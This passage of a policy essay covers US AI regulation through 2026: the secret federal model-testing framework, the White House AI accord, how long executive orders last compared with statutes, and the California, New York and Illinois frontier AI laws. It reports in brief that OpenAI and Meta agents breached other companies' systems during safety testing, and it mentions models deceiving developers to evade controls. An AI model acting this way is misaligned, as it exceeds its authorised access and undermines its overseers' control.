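The framework also had no public standard for reporting incidents. The need for one had become more urgent in July, when, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Meta soon became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Biden's order did not require developers to report incidents either, though BIS could have asked about them under its proposed rule.

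The secrecy drew complaints from groups with otherwise different aims. Smaller AI companies objected that the rules were hidden from them, and critics warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start. A company chosen as a trusted partner can use a new model before its competitors, and the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn which companies the framework covered, what criteria officials used or who received early access.

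BIS had to publish its 2024 proposal for comment because the rule would have been binding, whereas a voluntary framework doesn't require this step. The government can also justify keeping the test questions secret, but it is harder to see why the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners had to be secret, since neither would help a hacker.

CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and no public version is known to have appeared in the following three months. The number of models the NSA has designated is not publicly known either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the process has changed any release since GPT-5.6.

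### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as evidence that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

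Executive Order 14434 tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), finds that the order imposes no obligations on private parties. The order also gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition of the technology, but only Congress could adopt it.

The accord had no detailed timetable until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates in the White House's statement:

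- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards in place. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date.

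The accord goes further than either executive order in one way, by covering how a company supervises its models during testing and use. The summer's breaches happened during tests, before any release, so a 30-day preview would have come too late. But the board committee is part of the company, which also hires the auditor, and none of the published dates involves sending findings to the government. As of early December, no deadline had passed, so there was nothing yet to audit.

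Arnold & Porter suggest that the accord's commitments could still gain some legal weight by shaping expectations of reasonable conduct. If a model caused damage, victims who sued could cite the commitments as evidence of what a careful developer does, even against a company that never signed. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the court, and it would help only after the damage had occurred.

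On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to implement the accord, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such an organisation, but its authority over them comes from a statute. Without a statute, an AI equivalent could discipline only the companies that agreed to join.

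The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It deals with people who misuse or attack AI systems, which leaves developers' safety practices to Clayton.

### Necessity or discretion

The publication Transformer sees the June order as evidence that sufficiently capable models force any government to act, whatever its politics. The chronology fits that view, since Trump had promised to remove barriers to AI and his officials still ended up wanting to examine models before release. Seeing what one model could do persuaded them, after warnings about future models had not been enough in 2025.

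This explains the administration's decision to act better than it explains the content of the order. After Mythos, the administration could still have chosen a compulsory process over a voluntary one, or a published framework over a secret one. The argument between Sacks and those who wanted stricter checks settled whether the process would be voluntary, and it could have gone the other way. The June order also has no similar response to the biological risks that worried Biden's officials, perhaps because no model has yet demonstrated them as publicly.

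The R Street Institute, whose Adam Thierer had criticised Biden for making AI law by decree, fears that officials will use their discretion against companies they dislike. A Cato Institute analyst raised a similar concern when Trump signed the order. The obvious example is Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A few months later it became the first company to need a licence to give foreigners access to its models.

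The evidence for retaliation is only circumstantial. Officials had received a specific warning about a jailbreak, met Anthropic's staff almost daily, and withdrew the controls once the company had improved its safeguards. They also restricted OpenAI, which had no similar dispute with the administration. But Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference came from the models or from the companies' standing with the White House. This uncertainty matters because a developer that fears retaliation may agree to things the law does not require.

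Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order in its subtitle as "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules allow for the 30 days, since the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. Opponents of Biden's reporting duty had made the same prediction about his order.

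The new order is weaker than the old one, as some say, because it made a requirement voluntary and dropped most of the risks the old order covered. In practice, however, Trump's officials stopped a model from being offered for 18 days, which Biden's never did. The stronger criticism is that the new arrangement is more arbitrary. In 2024, a developer could calculate how many operations its training used, read BIS's draft rule and know what it would have to report. In December 2026, it has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered, under criteria it may not be allowed to see, and the answer does not bind the Commerce Department.

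## Would a statute have lasted longer?

A federal statute requiring the same reports would almost certainly have remained law after 20 January 2025, because Trump could not have repealed it alone. Companies might still have stopped reporting, because a government can leave a law unenforced or unfunded. Legislatures can also delay a law, as those in Europe and Colorado did with AI laws before the laws' main duties began. Congress was not ready to pass such a statute in 2023, so Biden's practical alternative to an order was to keep relying on voluntary commitments.

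### What repeal would have taken

To repeal a statute, Trump would have needed a House majority and, in practice, 60 of the 100 senators, because a minority can otherwise block an ordinary bill by filibuster. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in January 2025, so at least seven senators from outside the party would have had to vote for repeal. Congress can pass a budget bill by simple majority, but Senate rules largely confine such bills to spending and taxes. A budget bill could have cut funding for handling the reports more easily than it could have ended the duty to send them.

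The reporting duty would have had a statute's full protection only if Congress had written it into the text, because a regulation is easier to cancel than the statute behind it. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers can cancel a recent rule by simple majority with the President's signature, and the agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law. A new Congress can also cancel rules from roughly the last five months of the previous one. BIS proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, so if it had finished the rule before Biden left office, the new Congress could have cancelled it and barred a later administration from reviving it.

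### How long orders and laws last

Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and about three quarters have never been formally revoked. Only about 11% of the non-ceremonial orders were revoked during the next presidential term.

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied the orders that Presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an order will be revoked at each point, given that it has lasted until then. Thrower found that both the fixed features of an order and changes in the political climate around it help explain how long it lasts. An order is more likely to be revoked under a President who disagrees with the one who signed it.

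Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* finds that executive orders made during conflict between the President and Congress last longer, and attributes this to "higher quality and consensus". Biden signed Order 14110 while Republicans controlled the House, so based on this finding it would have been more likely than most orders to last, but it was in force for less than 15 months. One case can't refute a statistical tendency, and the explanation may not apply here, since Biden issued the order on his own and not as a compromise with House Republicans.

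Counting only revocations understates how often Presidents change each other's orders. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* finds that later orders altered half of those issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31% and amending 21%, with some changed in more than one way. It also finds that Presidents alter fewer orders when they face a hostile or cohesive Congress or strong public disapproval. Trump did not face a hostile House or Senate in January 2025.

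The historical averages may also understate how likely an order signed today is to be revoked. When Trump first took office in 2017, he revoked 11 of Obama's orders. On his first day in 2025, he revoked 78 measures, though not all were executive orders. The averages also include many orders that nobody had a reason to fight over.

An order's chance of surviving also depends on what it does. Presidents have revoked 21% of the non-ceremonial orders that directly moved, released or committed government property or staff, compared with 30% of the rest. A successor gains less by revoking an order whose results are hard to undo. The research computing pilot already had its machines and partners in place, and it survived Trump's revocation. The reporting duty needed officials to keep asking for information, and it ended when they stopped.

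*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined which significant laws Congress later amended, and found that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Durability also depends on whether government was divided and whether the House and Senate disagreed at the time of passage, and on later political conditions and court decisions. A frontier AI law passed in 2023 or 2024 would have needed votes from both parties in a divided Congress, so on this evidence it would have been relatively fragile.

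These studies do not show how much longer a statute lasts than an order, because an amendment, unlike a revocation, can leave a law in force and even strengthen it. A statute that Congress amends ten times may still impose its main duty throughout. The main reason to expect that a statute would have lasted longer is therefore that statutes are difficult to repeal.

### Penalties, money and a mandate

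Congress could have set a penalty large enough to matter to an AI company. Biden had no power to raise the DPA's maximum fine of $10,000. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but that is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies subject to the penalty, so the risk of a public lawsuit may deter a company more than the fine.

A statute could also have named AI developers and listed the information they had to provide. BIS would then not have needed to argue that a test for biological weapons helped it administer a law about defence production. Congress could have required the Commerce Department to collect the reports, and someone injured by its failure to do so might have persuaded a court to enforce the requirement. Biden's order expressly created no right that could be enforced in court. But agencies do not always carry out mandates on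 time, and OMB issued its first guidance on AI late.

A statute would not necessarily have secured funding, because Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation for fiscal year 2024, but Congress then appropriated only about $9 billion. Similarly, California's frontier AI law provides for a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

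### Do companies invest in a duty they expect to last?

A company plausibly has more reason to hire compliance staff and build secure reporting systems if it expects to need them for years, but there is little direct evidence of this for frontier AI. According to the legislative findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers reported consistently. A durable law may therefore change the behavior of lagging companies more than that of the leaders.

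The argument is stronger for businesses that would exist only because of the law. An earlier version of the California bill required outside audits, but only from 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the delay would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. An auditing firm has to train people before it has clients, so it needs some confidence that clients will come, which an executive order signed a year before a presidential election could not provide.

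A statute doesn't remove the uncertainty if companies expect another legislature to change it. The audit requirement was dropped before California passed its law. A company that expects Congress to override state rules soon also has a reason to wait before spending much to comply with them.

### When a law exists but its duties do not apply

The TikTok ban is the clearest warning that a president can decline to enforce a statute. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app from American app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and it took effect two days later. On 20 January, the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times.

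He could have treated an AI reporting law the same way. If only the Commerce Department could receive the reports and enforce the requirement, a Secretary who did not want them could have stopped sending questions and stopped pursuing companies that did not answer. The law would still have had some effect, because the federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and a cautious company might have kept reporting in case the next administration sued. The unenforced TikTok law also kept pressure on the app's owner, and a new joint venture took over the app's American operations in January 2026. But a reporting system needs officials to read the reports, and the threat of a future lawsuit would not have ensured that anyone did.

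The European Union delayed part of its AI Act by passing another law. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started. The European Commission had argued for more time because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

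Europe delayed only part of the Act. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which are closer to Biden's reporting requirement, had already begun in August 2025. The high-risk rules also still had fixed dates in law, while nobody in Washington was obliged to revive the BIS proposal.

Colorado went further with its AI Act of May 2024, which would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. xAI and the federal Justice Department then sued, but Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic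 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Colorado dropped its original duties before they applied to any company, under the same governor who had signed them. The EU also retreated without a hostile successor taking power. A statute is most vulnerable after it passes but before it takes effect, when companies can describe its costs in detail and nobody can yet point to benefits.

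Technology can also overtake a law that is hard to change. In *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, Merrill (2018) counts the Sherman Antitrust Act and the Administrative Procedure Act among the framework statutes that Congress now finds very difficult to amend, and expects political polarization to make amending them even harder. That would be a serious problem for an AI law built around a fixed number of training operations. The Commerce Department could have changed Biden's threshold by regulation, without Congress.

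Legislators can give an agency the same freedom in a statute by writing the duty to report into the law and letting the agency adjust the threshold, so the difficulty is partly one of drafting. But unless Congress also set limits, a hostile administration could raise the threshold until the law covered nobody.

### The bills that Congress did not pass

Biden had no statute to sign in place of the order. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that would have required developers of advanced models to obtain licences from an independent body, but it remained an outline. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced a narrower bill that November, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which included risk assessments and certification for some high-impact uses of AI.

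Congress came closer to agreement on the AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell and colleagues from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a basis in statute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it and the Thune-Klobuchar bill that July. In September the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, to create a similar centre within NIST.

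None of these bills became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, partly because members disagreed about whether AI needed new rules at all. Schumer's bipartisan working group also spent months on closed forums before publishing a policy roadmap in May 2024, which left committees to write the legislation less than six months before an election. After the election, Republicans who opposed Biden's approach could wait until they controlled the Senate and the White House. Ted Cruz, a critic of the order, was about to become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee.

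More than 60 companies and organisations, including leading AI developers, urged Congress in October 2024 to authorise the institute before the end of the year. Congressional leaders left the authorisation out of the annual defence law that December. The request was modest because the institute already existed and its tests were voluntary. If Congress could not pass that, it was very unlikely to pass a compulsory reporting law with a penalty for refusing.

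An institute established by statute would have been harder for Trump's Commerce Secretary to close or remake by announcement. Passing the institute bills would have protected the government's ability to run voluntary tests. But the bills would not have required companies to report their training runs, so that duty would still have depended on Biden's order.

### Three states adopt the 10^26 threshold

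State legislatures passed AI safety laws after Congress had failed to do so. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes its successor, SB 53, as a transparency bill that drew on a report by the governor's expert group. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with laws that use much of its wording.

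| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, with final amendments on 27 March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 training operations | The same | The same |
| "Large" developer | Annual revenue over $500 million | The same | The same |
| Published documents | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | Similar duties |
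| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | Must report |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Higher for repeat violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

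All three states copied the general threshold from Biden's revoked order, and the California law repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". New York originally also required a model to have cost more than $100 million in computing, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the final version matches California's. The California law omits the order's lower threshold for biological models and its requirement that owners of large computing clusters report them.

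California's law also counts later training towards the total, which the BIS draft failed to do. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident has to involve a model that helps with weapons, commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency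 Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

The law makes a company's promises enforceable, because the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework. This improves on the voluntary White House commitments of 2023. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A business that finds a safeguard too expensive can therefore lawfully weaken it.

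The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Under this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which injured no one.

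New York's law gives officials more power. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, including further reporting requirements. Large developers must also register and, if privately held, identify anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original law imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Before the law took effect, amendments adopted many of California's definitions and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes, delayed enforcement until January 2027.

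The Illinois law includes the audit requirement that California dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies annual outside audits as the notable difference from the other two laws. The requirement begins in 2028, which gives auditors some time to prepare but leaves developers a year to seek changes. The firm dates Governor JB Pritzker's signature to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

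Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three states' laws also apply to developers elsewhere whose models people in those states can use. A company is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for users in other states, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard".

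### Washington's campaign against state laws

The federal government responded first with another executive order. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). He directed the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks.

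An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To override one, which lawyers call preemption, the President needs a valid federal law that does so. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, made this objection within days. The administration's other measures have the same weakness. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation, which has no legal force. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to do this.

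Federal pressure can still work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its law while lawsuits were pending, although it had already postponed the law for its own reasons. In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California's. In February 2026 a White House office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in 2027. A bill is much easier to stop than an enacted law, and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all remained on the books in early December 2026.

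Congress could override state AI laws but has not agreed on how. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, fearing that technology companies would use it to challenge state protections in court.

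Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. Under section 9(b), no state could add "new substantive obligations" for developers on disclosing risks, undergoing outside audits or reporting incidents, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. States could keep generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that use AI and protections for children.

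On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would let a state keep a law that protects people more than the federal one does, while federal law would override weaker state rules. Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult. For instance, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than a 15-day one, but a state with the shorter deadline might define an incident more narrowly.

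Technology companies want a single rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents them, estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) attributes $561 billion of that to extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is poor evidence about the frontier laws, which cover few developers and mostly don't restrict how ordinary businesses use AI.

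The argument about inconsistent definitions is better, especially for small businesses subject to many kinds of state AI laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also gave the example of laws that require websites to verify ages while limiting the personal data they can keep. Fiefia accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objected to a three-year freeze, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

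No preemption bill had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the present Congress in January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would require two thirds of both chambers. The barriers that would have protected a statute in 2025 could therefore prevent Congress from passing one in 2027.

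### How much the state laws can prove

SB 53 has survived a year of federal opposition to state AI laws, which is some evidence that statutes are durable. But it has not faced what ended Biden's order, a new chief executive who opposed it. Newsom was still governor in early December 2026, and neither New York nor Illinois had a new governor hostile to its law. Trump could revoke Biden's order himself, but he cannot repeal a state law, although he can sue over it or withhold federal money.

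The record is also short. California's law had been in force for about 11 months, and the other two had not taken effect. The first official public account of how companies have used California's incident reporting system will be an anonymous, aggregated summary, which state officials do not have to publish until 1 January 2027.

SB 53's duties are also milder in important respects. Unlike Biden's order, it does not require companies to report planned training in advance. It mostly requires them to publish information when they release a model and to submit confidential summaries of internal risks. A state official may learn of a training run only when the public does. Companies and legislators may have tolerated SB 53 because it required less, and a tougher statute might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was.

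California's threshold shows both the strength and the rigidity of a statute. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature must pass another law to change the threshold.

### Combining an order with a statute

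An order can last longer when it carries out a task that Congress requires, which helps explain why most of the safeguards in Biden's OMB memoranda survived. The DPA was a weaker legal basis for the reporting duty because it allows the President to demand information but does not require it, and that authority is temporary. Congress could combine a statute's durability with an order's flexibility by requiring frontier developers to report while letting the executive branch choose the questions and update the threshold.

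An order can also test a rule before legislators adopt it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to show how a President might permanently change policy on behalf of a group too weak to win in Congress. In the model, the President's action starts a feedback loop that gradually softens opposition and makes the policy harder to reverse. Something like this began with the AI Safety Institute. Companies that had worked with it asked Congress to make it permanent, but they did not succeed before Biden left office.

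Three states have since put into law the 10^26 threshold, which Biden introduced as an interim figure. But legislators copied the number without learning much from its trial, because BIS collected one round of answers and kept them confidential. The order would have been more useful as an experiment if BIS had published an anonymous summary of the answers, as California will do with its incident reports. Legislators could then have judged whether the threshold covered the right companies and whether officials learned anything new from the answers.

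Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of compliance with the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard has to be at least substantially equivalent to the state's rules and aim to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. New York has a similar provision. If federal officials later withdrew the standard, California would have to end the substitution, and its own reporting rules would apply again. A President could therefore create a single national system for incident reports by executive action, with state law as the fallback if a successor abolished it. The framework under Trump's June 2026 order could not serve this purpose as it stood in September, because it had no public standard for reporting incidents.
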